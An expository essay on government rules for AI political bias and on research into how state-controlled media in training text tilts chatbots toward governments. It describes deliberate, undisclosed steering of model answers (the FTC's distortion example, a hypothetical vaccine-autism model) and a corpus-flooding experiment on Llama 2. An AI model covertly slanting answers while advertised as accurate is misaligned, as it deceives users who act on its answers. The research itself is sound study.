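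Correcting for bias can also improve accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that more than 90% of AI-generated images of judges showed men, although 34% of real judges are women. Moving the share of women towards 34% would make the images more accurate, whereas changing the race of a medieval pope makes an image less accurate. An adjustment for diversity can therefore bring results closer to the evidence baseline or further from it, so the results need to be checked.

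EFF accepts that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but worries that large contracts will lead companies to change the models they sell to everyone else. That seems plausible because maintaining a separate model for the government costs money, although a company could limit the changes to a system prompt for its government customers.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the practical rules on 11 December 2025. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. At a minimum, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They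 may also ask what the developer did in training to affect factual accuracy, which outputs its filters block, and what it changed to comply with regulations from any government other than the US federal government, such as a state or foreign government. The memo suggests tests with pairs of political prompts as one kind of evidence, but sets no pass mark. It discourages agencies from demanding a model's parameters, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

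This approach relies heavily on what the seller chooses to test and report. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A proposed procurement rule of June 2026 would turn the principles into a standard contract clause. The wording that Szóka and colleagues quote omits the order's exception for judgements that users request or can readily see. Under that wording, a contractor would have reason to worry about a model that writes a partisan speech when asked, even though this is an ordinary request for a writing assistant.

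### Deception as the test

The Federal Trade Commission's proposal of 1 July 2026 covers products that companies sell to the public, not only those the government buys. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on it, after a presidential order in December 2025 told the agency to issue a policy statement. American law bans deceptive business practices, which the agency defines as those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice.

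Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking". According to the FTC, such advertising leads users to expect a model to aim for the best answer to their question. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company may break the law if it steers answers towards a goal that users neither requested nor would expect. The agency's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, do not count. A company can also avoid liability by telling users clearly and persistently about its other objectives.

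To see the case for this approach, suppose a company's owner believes vaccines cause autism and has the company's model trained to hint at it, while advertising the model as accurate. A parent can't detect this and may act on the answer. The FTC could object without favouring any political outlook, because the fault would be the mismatch between how the model was advertised and how it was designed. The owner could still sell a model openly devoted to that belief. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, criticises much of the proposal but accepts several of its foundations: that a company's motive is irrelevant if it misleads people, that a notice buried in the terms of service is inadequate, and that deliberate steering differs from technical error.

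The evidence behind the proposal is thin. To show that consumers trust AI, the FTC says they accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. The figure comes from an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues reply that the rest may be busy or lazy. Sayyed adds that people who rely on a model may still expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC's evidence that companies secretly distort facts is one news story about an employee's remarks.

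Opponents mainly object that the government would become an official arbiter of truth. In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because the agency could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. Szóka and colleagues argue that the same applies to a chatbot advertised as accurate. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, in which the Supreme Court wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that a future Commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccine safety.

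This objection is very strong for immigration, where no official could determine the accurate level. It also applies to vaccines, even though the three groups concede that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, because official judgement on factual questions can change without new evidence. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies have not ruled out a link. No study can show that a risk is exactly zero, so the same reasoning would count against almost any statement that something is safe. If a regulator had treated the agency's page as the standard of accuracy, it could have concluded that a model had an ideological objective because it kept giving the better-supported answer.

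Opponents also object to the disclosures as compelled speech. US courts let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. A notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither, because the developer probably thinks its choices make the answers better. The three groups would accept some factual disclosures, such as the sources of training data or the existing system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of system prompts. Disclosing system prompts would expose hidden instructions, but not preferences the model acquired from its training text or its raters.

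Arnold & Porter, a law firm, expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the Constitution does not protect, and leaving editorial judgement alone. That reply works better when a company has made a specific promise than when it has made a general boast about truth, which courts often treat as puffery, or exaggeration that customers don't take literally. Sayyed suggests confining the policy to claims that investigators can verify, such as whether a model consulted the sources it named or avoided the data it was supposed to. The FTC could then act against a company that advertised a model as free of state propaganda but knowingly trained it on state news, without ruling on any of the model's opinions. This narrower policy would cover fewer cases, but it answers most of the arbiter objection.

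It would also help with the proposal's own failure to treat cases equally. The proposal's examples of improper steering include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts some refusals on grounds such as cybersecurity. Sayyed observes that an unexpected safety refusal also steers the user away from what she wanted. There may be good reasons to permit such refusals, but they have to come from evidence about what consumers expect.

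Some supporters want the policy to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the proposal an important step but also wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by adversarial governments. Such a label would describe where the information came from, so nobody would have to decide whether it was true.

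The proposal also raises the question of which government may set the standard. The FTC argues that federal law can override a state law that pushes companies into undisclosed steering, and points to Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Sayyed replies that a company could satisfy both governments by complying with Colorado's law and telling its users so.

The Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists it as a proposal with no effective date. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the entry records neither a final version nor a withdrawal. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets existing law. It would not have the force of law, so the agency would still have to persuade a court in each case.

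### China's content standard

China sets the content of the standard directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers and users to uphold "socialist core values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom, as the Communist Party understands them. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, even if a provider discloses that its model has other values.

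The Chinese and American standards overlap in their wording. The Chinese measures call for accurate and reliable output, and tell developers to improve the truthfulness, objectivity and diversity of their training data. Both governments also name ideas they want kept out. But the legal consequences are very different. An American company can ignore the procurement order if it does not sell to the government, and under the FTC's proposal it could keep a political slant by disclosing it. A Chinese provider must keep prohibited content out of its public service whatever it tells its users.

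None of the four baselines can justify the Chinese rule, because its standard is loyalty to official doctrine. A model could describe vaccines correctly, present several views on immigration, and still have to avoid a well-documented criticism of the Party. Diverse training data would not prevent this, because even if the model learned the criticism, its developer would have a legal duty to stop the model from repeating it.

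## How state-controlled media reaches a model through its training text

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so China's content rules do not apply to them. But they train their models on web text, and a good deal of Chinese web text repeats what the government wrote or selected. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six linked studies to test whether this text makes American models more favourable to the Chinese government, and whether something similar happens with other governments. They accept that the results of each study on its own could be explained in other ways, so their argument depends on how well the six fit together.

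State-coordinated media is news that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. The term covers an article that a commercial newspaper prints because the Communist Party's Publicity Department told it to.

### Official wording in a public corpus

The researchers first looked for state-coordinated media in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. They compared its roughly 189 million documents with two collections of such media. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022, which some of the same researchers had earlier traced to government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought using approved material.

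To find copied passages, they counted the five-word sequences that two documents shared. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity score is the number of shared sequences divided by √(*ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in each document. Two articles with 500 sequences each reach the threshold of 0.2 when they share 100. A web page with 2,000 sequences must share 200 with a 500-sequence article to reach it. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of them involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

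About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ran from 3.28% to 23.98%, with the highest figure for meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Pages about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate, so it is unlikely that the method simply flags ordinary Chinese prose. Most matched pages shared only some passages with an official article, and many combined several unrelated items, so a match does not mean that a whole page is propaganda. A page that quoted an official statement at length to attack it could also match.

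Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in the corpus. A developer who blocked every government and news site on the researchers' lists would therefore keep most of the matched documents. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. In UC San Diego's press release *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*, one of the researchers says the same phrasing moves through "newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages".

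Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in a typical corpus than Chinese Wikipedia. This figure, the study's most quoted, needs some care because it compares pages that share official wording, wherever they appear, with pages from Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which lowers the ratio to about 12.

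### Phrases that commercial models know by heart

OpenAI and Anthropic might have removed official text before training, and outsiders can't inspect their corpora. But models can reproduce some passages that appeared many times in their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested for memorised phrases. They selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the real ending.

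The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, and no larger a share of the ordinary ones. One model completed a sentence about Xi Jinping Thought word for word, including the "Two Upholds", a Party slogan about loyalty to Xi and the central leadership. Several of the ordinary phrases were website notices, such as a statement that reprinted articles do not reflect the site's views.

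Repeated exposure in training is a better explanation for why models complete slogans easily than the idea that there is only one way to finish them. The researchers counted the endings that followed each opening in CulturaX and found a single ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases but only 6.5% of the official ones. Predictability should therefore have made the ordinary phrases easier to complete.

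The models could have learned these slogans from company websites as easily as from newspapers. The researchers also tried random three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted news, and the models reproduced some of them, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training text. But a model can reproduce a slogan without becoming more favourable to the government, so the researchers needed an experiment to test whether the training text had that effect.

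### Adding official text to a small model

The ideal experiment would train a large commercial model twice, once with state-coordinated media and once without, but that would be enormously expensive. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a fairly small model from Meta with downloadable parameters. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, so it probably included almost none of the official text.

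The researchers trained three versions of Llama 2, each on up to 64,000 documents. The first was trained on scripted news, the second on unscripted news from state-controlled media, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages without detectable official wording. The two sets of news articles matched in broad topic, year and length, and the web pages matched them in length. The researchers then trained every version on the same 6,706 example answers, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of a Llama 2 model trained on the example answers but no extra Chinese text.

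After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on unscripted state news or web pages also made its answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

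All three versions were trained on Chinese text, so the language alone cannot explain the difference between them. Differences in broad subject matter are also an unlikely explanation, because the two sets of news were roughly matched by subject. But categories such as "business and finance" are broad enough that the scripted articles may still have covered more flattering stories.

We can infer little about commercial models from the size of the effect. The extra training text was all scripted news, whereas about one in sixty Chinese documents in CulturaX matched official text. Llama was also trained on the official text last, and later text tends to influence a model more. The effect weakened when the researchers translated the example answers into Chinese, which matters because commercial developers train their models on answers in many languages. However, the main result held in a second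 small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment seems to demonstrate a plausible mechanism, as the researchers conclude.

The scripted news articles were in Simplified Chinese, but training on them also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in Simplified Chinese, followed by Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with Simplified Chinese. English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

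### The same question in Chinese and English

If official text has the most effect in its own language, a commercial model that learned from it should give more favourable answers about the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, after publicly registering their study design. They asked questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine assistants fluent in Chinese then chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which prompt had produced it.

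For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. So GPT-3.5's answers in Chinese were more favorable on questions about China, but not across all subjects.

The 52.8% is an average over control questions with opposite results. On some, most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt, and on others they preferred the answer to the English one, so the differences cancelled out. A larger test, with 828 questions about six countries and language models as judges, helps explain this. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. The reason could be Chinese state media, which often defend friendly governments,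 or it could be wider Chinese opinion.

In this larger test, the gap on questions about China was wider for each company's bigger model. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o did so 84.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Correcting the judges' verdicts with a sample of human verdicts made little difference.

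Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English is useful because it requires no access to the training data, but it can't show why the answers differ. Raters who work in Chinese may prefer different answers from raters who work in English, and many Chinese writers sincerely approve of their government. The comparison also can't show which answer is skewed. English-language reporting on China has its own leanings, and a fair Chinese answer would look favourable to the government beside a hostile English one, so someone still has to check both answers against the evidence.

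The researchers repeated the test with questions from real people, in case their own wording had produced the result. They took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The four models again favoured Chinese leaders and institutions more in Chinese.

An estimated 1.7% of the Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat dataset are about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, people asked for new text 46 times, often a school essay or a work document, and sought an answer or opinion only 29 times. WildChat users received free access in exchange for sharing their conversations, so they may not be typical. But if other users make similar requests, much of the slant may reach people through essays and reports that they do not know a model helped to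 write.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control causes the gap, other governments that control their media should benefit in the same way. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers, so that one government's rules affect most writing in that language. Languages such as Thai and Turkish meet this threshold, unlike English. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders, a campaign group for journalists.

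The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured the country in its own language. In the countries with the freest media, such as Norway and Denmark, results were similar in the two languages or slightly less favourable in the national language.

The researchers asked another 1,110 questions about the United States and China in the same 37 languages to check whether answers in languages such as Uzbek or Turkmen are just more favorable to every country. The answers generally showed no link with press freedom. The researchers also tried Spanish and Chinese in place of English as the language of comparison. The pattern remained, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese. Other measures of media freedom gave similar results.

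The study still shows only a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways, including how much text their people put online and how well models handle their languages. Some of the questions about leaders were also about opposition figures, and a positive answer about one of them does not favour the government, although the results were similar across question types. The case that media control is the cause therefore relies on the Chinese studies, where the researchers found the official text and tested its effect.

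### Newer models and a blind spot

The makers of the models used in these audits have since replaced them, so the researchers repeated several of the audits on newer models and published the results on the project's website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Good Authority reports that the link with press freedom also appears in GPT-5.5's answers.

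The new figures are not strictly comparable with the old ones. In the original audits, judges compared refusals like any other answer, and refusals usually lost. The new audits leave out any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the six-country test, so its result covers only about three-quarters of them. In the 37-country test, according to *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%.

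Newer and larger models have memorised more official phrases, according to *Memorization Evidence*, but changes in the test may account for part of the increase. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without commenting on it, allowed them longer answers, and counted a match anywhere in the answer. They also counted matches anywhere in the old models' answers, but a longer answer has more places where a match can occur.

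Comparing a model's answers in two languages can't detect a slant that is equally strong in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers to questions about China were very favourable even in English, and described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase. Its answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable of the two only 59% of the time, which could make the model look nearly neutral.

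*Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by also comparing different models in the same language. It uses the Bradley–Terry method to estimate a strength for each combination of model and language from many paired comparisons. If two combinations have strengths *a* and *b*, the first gives the more favourable answer with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China is about 40 times the average, so it would give the more favourable answer in about 40 of every 41 comparisons with an average competitor. Much of that strength may come from DeepSeek's duty to follow Chinese content rules, so it is weak evidence about the influence of training text.

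A company could make a model's Chinese and English answers similar without removing the influence of state-controlled media. Waight and colleagues give the example of a product that secretly translates every question into one language before the model answers it. Chinese and English users would then get similar answers, but both would also get any slant the model had learned in that language.

### Two scripts for one language

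Translating a question can change its meaning or tone. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, largely avoided this problem by comparing Simplified Chinese, the main script in mainland China, with Traditional Chinese, the main script in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A question can have the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model receives different symbols and may draw on different parts of its training text.

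The method first appeared in Ahmed and Knockel's *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024). They also searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found pages from all but one, the Macao government's website. A developer who uses Common Crawl without filtering it will therefore almost certainly collect official text. The match rates in CulturaX are a better guide to how much, because a single page from each site would have produced the same count in Common Crawl.

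The later study tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers asked each to "tell me about" 582 terms censored on the Chinese internet, 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained, and 65 other sensitive subjects. They used 491 random nouns as a control and repeated every prompt ten times. Answers could differ greatly between Simplified and Traditional Chinese. In one pair of ChatGPT answers about the Uyghurs, the Simplified answer described their festivals and music and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while the Traditional answer described surveillance, camps and genocide.

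Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, to score thousands of answers. They trained it on articles from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that must follow Chinese censorship rules, and Chinese Wikipedia, which does not. It sorted unseen articles from the two almost perfectly. On news, it correctly labelled 93% of articles from Chinese state media as censored and 87% of articles from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* as uncensored, for an overall accuracy of 91%. This is good evidence that it learned more than the style of two encyclopedias. But state media and *The New York Times* also differ in topics and house style, so it may be detecting those differences as well as censorship.

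With prompts in Chinese, the classifier labelled significantly more Simplified than Traditional answers as censored for GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2. Llama showed the same difference on the random nouns, so something other than censorship must explain at least part of its result. GPT-4o and the Gemini models did not, which makes them the clearest cases. For the two Claude models, the classifier labelled almost no Simplified answers as censored but many Traditional ones.

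Refusals support the theory even less. The seven models refused 9,835 times in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in Simplified, and the researchers counted a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias. They conclude that every model showed some evidence of censorship bias. This is true by their criteria but stronger than the results justify. They acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could produce similar gaps.

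The comparison may also miss some of the influence. In the Llama 2 experiment, scripted news in Simplified characters made answers in Traditional characters more favourable too, so official text may shift both sides of the comparison.

### Flooding and deletion

A government can make a corpus more favourable to itself by flooding it with official text or by removing criticism, either by deleting it or by making people too afraid to publish it. Suppose 100 web pages discuss a provincial governor, 60 of them favourable and 40 critical. If the government adds 100 favourable pages, 40 of 200 are critical, or 20%. If it instead deletes 25 critical pages, 15 of the remaining 75 are critical, also 20%. A model that matched these proportions would praise the governor equally often in both cases.

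A model could still learn different things from the two corpora. Flooding leaves all 40 critical pages in place, so a model might be able to describe a scandal when asked about it directly, whereas deletion may have removed every account of the scandal.

| Evidence | Flooding | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Official wording in CulturaX | Found directly | Not measured, because a search finds only what remains |
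| Memorised phrases | Suggest repeated exposure | Not measured |
| Extra pretraining of Llama 2 | Tested directly, in a small model | Not tested |
| Gaps between languages, and their link with press freedom | Would produce them | Would also produce them |
| Gaps between Simplified and Traditional Chinese | Would produce them | Would also produce them |

Flooding therefore has much better direct support. Waight and colleagues expect it to work best when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its main ideas in the same words, and writes in a language with little other text. Their small study of national vaccination schedules suggested that public health agencies can also influence models in a similar way.

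Censors' deletion of criticism plausibly affects models too, but its effect is harder to isolate. A version of Llama 2 trained on ordinary Chinese web pages became more favourable to the government, even though the researchers had removed pages with detectable official wording. Censors may already have deleted criticism from the remaining pages. But the people who wrote them may also have approved of the government, or the search may have missed official influence that was worded differently.

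Individual answers also hint at whether flooding or deletion shaped them. When Ahmed and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the Communist Party in Simplified Chinese, it answered that the Party's purpose is "to seek happiness for the Chinese people", a Party slogan, which suggests flooding. The Simplified Chinese answer about the Uyghurs is vague and contains no slogan, as one would expect after deletion. Cautious post-training could also have made it vague, and the Traditional Chinese answer shows that the information existed somewhere in the model. The classifier can't distinguish flooding from deletion because Baidu Baike combines both. Its staff review edits before publication, and its most sensitive pages must cite state media.

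Nobody can yet say how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers comes from what the Chinese government published and how much from what it removed, because neither team tested this directly. A direct test would start with a corpus that contains plenty of criticism of several governments. Researchers could delete the criticism of some governments, chosen at random, add official text about others, and leave the text about the rest unchanged. They could then train a small model on the result and ask it about all of the governments.

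## When a training corpus is diverse enough

Official Chinese wording reached the CulturaX corpus through company websites as well as newspapers, so a developer can't judge how diverse a corpus is by counting websites. A corpus can be diverse in four ways. Suppose ten news outlets report on a disputed election. A corpus that includes all ten has many sources. The sources are independent if each outlet did its own reporting instead of reprinting a ministry's script. The corpus has many viewpoints if some of the text defends the count and some calls it rigged. It has enough text on each viewpoint if a model trained on it can state both cases about as well as their supporters would.

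A corpus can have any one of these properties without the others. Ten reporters may work independently and all conclude that a vote count was honest. The transcript of a parliamentary debate contains many viewpoints but is a single source. If a viewpoint appears in only one blog post, the corpus includes it, but a model may never learn it.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn almost nothing from a source that makes up a small share of its training data (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*). They mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how well models recalled the facts. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix or less, and about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Training it longer on a 20% mix, until each biography had appeared about 200 times, made no difference.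 They suggest that a model has limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever lowers the average prediction penalty most.

Larger models have lower thresholds, so these percentages don't apply to commercial models, and recalling a birthplace is different from stating a political case. Still, a developer who adds a little exile journalism to a huge corpus may see no benefit. Gu and colleagues raised recall by using fewer biographies or condensing them, so that each fact appeared more often in training. Repeating a movement's main arguments might likewise work better than including everything it published, but someone would have to choose the arguments.

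### Counting independent sources

The effective number of sources measures how concentrated a corpus is. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 1/Σ*p*², where each *p* is the share of the text that one source supplies. If ten outlets supply equal amounts of text, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the effective number is 10. If eight of the ten reprint one script, they count as a single source with a share of 0.8. The squares then add up to 0.66, and the effective number falls to about 1.5.

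Outlets often rewrite a script instead of copying it. *The Vendi Score* (2022) extends effective numbers to items that are similar but not identical, and *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that match other diversity indices. In the version that matches the formula above, *n* equally weighted sources score *n*²/Σ*s*². Here *s* is the similarity of two sources, from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every ordered pair, including each source paired with itself. If the eight outlets rewrite the script so that any two of their versions have a similarity of 0.5, the ten outlets together score 4.2. At a similarity of 0.9, they score 1.8.

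Ecologists and economists have used such indices for decades, as *Measuring Data* (2022) recounts. In the reprinting example, a plain count of the separate sources gives 3, an index based on entropy gives 1.9, and one based on squared shares gives 1.5. The plain count gives rare sources the most weight, so a developer who wanted a corpus to look diverse would prefer it.

None of these scores measures viewpoint or accuracy. Ten outlets run separately by ten members of one party would still score 10. A score for a whole corpus is also of little use, because a corpus with millions of sources may contain only one script and two blogs about a particular election. Separate scores for each subject and language are more informative.

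### The case for hearing many voices

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill makes the classic argument that diversity exposes error. He argues that everyone is fallible, including the person who wants to suppress an opinion, so the suppressed opinion may be true. People can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, but only if the relevant facts and arguments reach them. He therefore thinks the best way to approach the truth is to hear what "persons of every variety of opinion" can say about a subject. Even false opinions are useful in his view, because people understand a truth better once they have seen it challenged.

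The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave a more exact argument in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time, but if all eleven always vote alike, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

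Partial copying does almost as much damage. If five of eleven outlets reprint one report on the election and the other six work independently, the majority is right about 62% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of three independent outlets would be. The theorem also implies that a majority is less accurate than a single outlet when each outlet is wrong more often than right. If the eleven independent outlets are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

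Sources that don't copy one another may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters share evidence, language and habits of thought, which usually leads them to make the same errors. Ten honest reporters who rely on the same false police statement will all be wrong. If we consider only cases in which the police statement was false, any remaining errors might be independent, but most of the reporters are probably wrong in those cases. That violates the theorem's other premise, that each source is more likely to be right than wrong.

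The theorem also requires a question that has a correct answer. It can apply to whether officials falsified the count or whether vaccines cause autism, but not to how many immigrants a country should admit.

### What a text predictor does with disagreement

Mill's first premise, that people are fallible, holds for training text, since any source may be wrong. A suppressed opinion reaches a model only if somebody published it and nobody deleted it. His premise that discussion corrects errors is doubtful here, because pretraining applies the same penalty for mispredicting the next word whether that word belongs to a good argument or a bad one. A model does learn from the rebuttals and retractions people have written, so it can benefit from past discussions. A trained model can also compare arguments when a user asks, provided it learned them or the user supplies them.

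Condorcet's argument requires counting votes, and whether a language model does this depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, a model draws words in proportion to their probabilities, and near temperature 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model imitating a set of equally weighted sources can't outperform the best of them on average at temperature 1, but can at low temperature, because it then gives the majority's answer. Chess models trained on games between people rated 1000 or lower played at a rating of about 1500 at low temperature. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the paper links to less diverse data.

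The most common answer can be right even if most of the sources are wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on text by 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right on only about 20% of a set of invented facts. At temperature 0 the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly, while at temperature 1 it did little better than a single expert. The model could outperform the experts because their errors were random. About 20 experts gave the right answer to a typical question, and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. If 30 of the 100 had repeated the same wrong answer, it would have outnumbered the right one by about 30 to 14.

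People often share misconceptions, but Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because the experts on each topic then supply most of the text about it. In political publishing, much of the text on a topic can instead come from those with an interest in controlling the account. Official wording in CulturaX was most common on pages about the Communist Party's own meetings, where the government has the most to gain from such control.

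Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training itself favours the truth when true and false text are equally common. He trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the score was about 49%, which indicates no preference. Another false rule, which corrupted only a single step, did lose some probability to the correct solution.

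These are tiny models doing school mathematics, and political claims are much messier. But a coherent story repeated by a government resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors. Including an equal number of true accounts may therefore not be enough to make a model favour them over the government's story.

A model could do better than counting if it learned which sources are reliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a reason why it might. In a collection of news articles, about 2% of the events mentioned carried the label "certain-false", and two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. If false statements cluster, tracking an article's reliability helps a model predict the next sentence. However, such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so some of the "false"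 mentions may be accurate denials.

Direct tests of whether models trust credible sources more give mixed results. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents and found that changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had little effect on what the models came to accept. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found clear preferences for credible sources, but it tested models that were already trained, in cases where a user gives the model several conflicting texts. It also proposes extra training to stop repetition from swaying the model.

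Picking the majority's answer works less well on questions of value. If 60% of the text about immigration favours lower numbers, a low-temperature model may argue for lower numbers nearly every time, so the setting that improves its answer about vaccines may hide a large minority's view about immigration. Even at ordinary settings, models produce less varied text than the text they were trained on. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared short continuations by three families of open models with the real ones. For the OLMo model, the effective number of distinguishable continuations was 339 in the training data, 297 when the model drew words in proportion to their probabilities, and 219 when it always took the most likely word. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the study measured variety of wording more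 than variety of opinion.

### The political balance of open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political lean of the data used to train three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral based on its vocabulary, political positions and selection of content. If only one model labelled a document neutral, they used the other model's left or right label.

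| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
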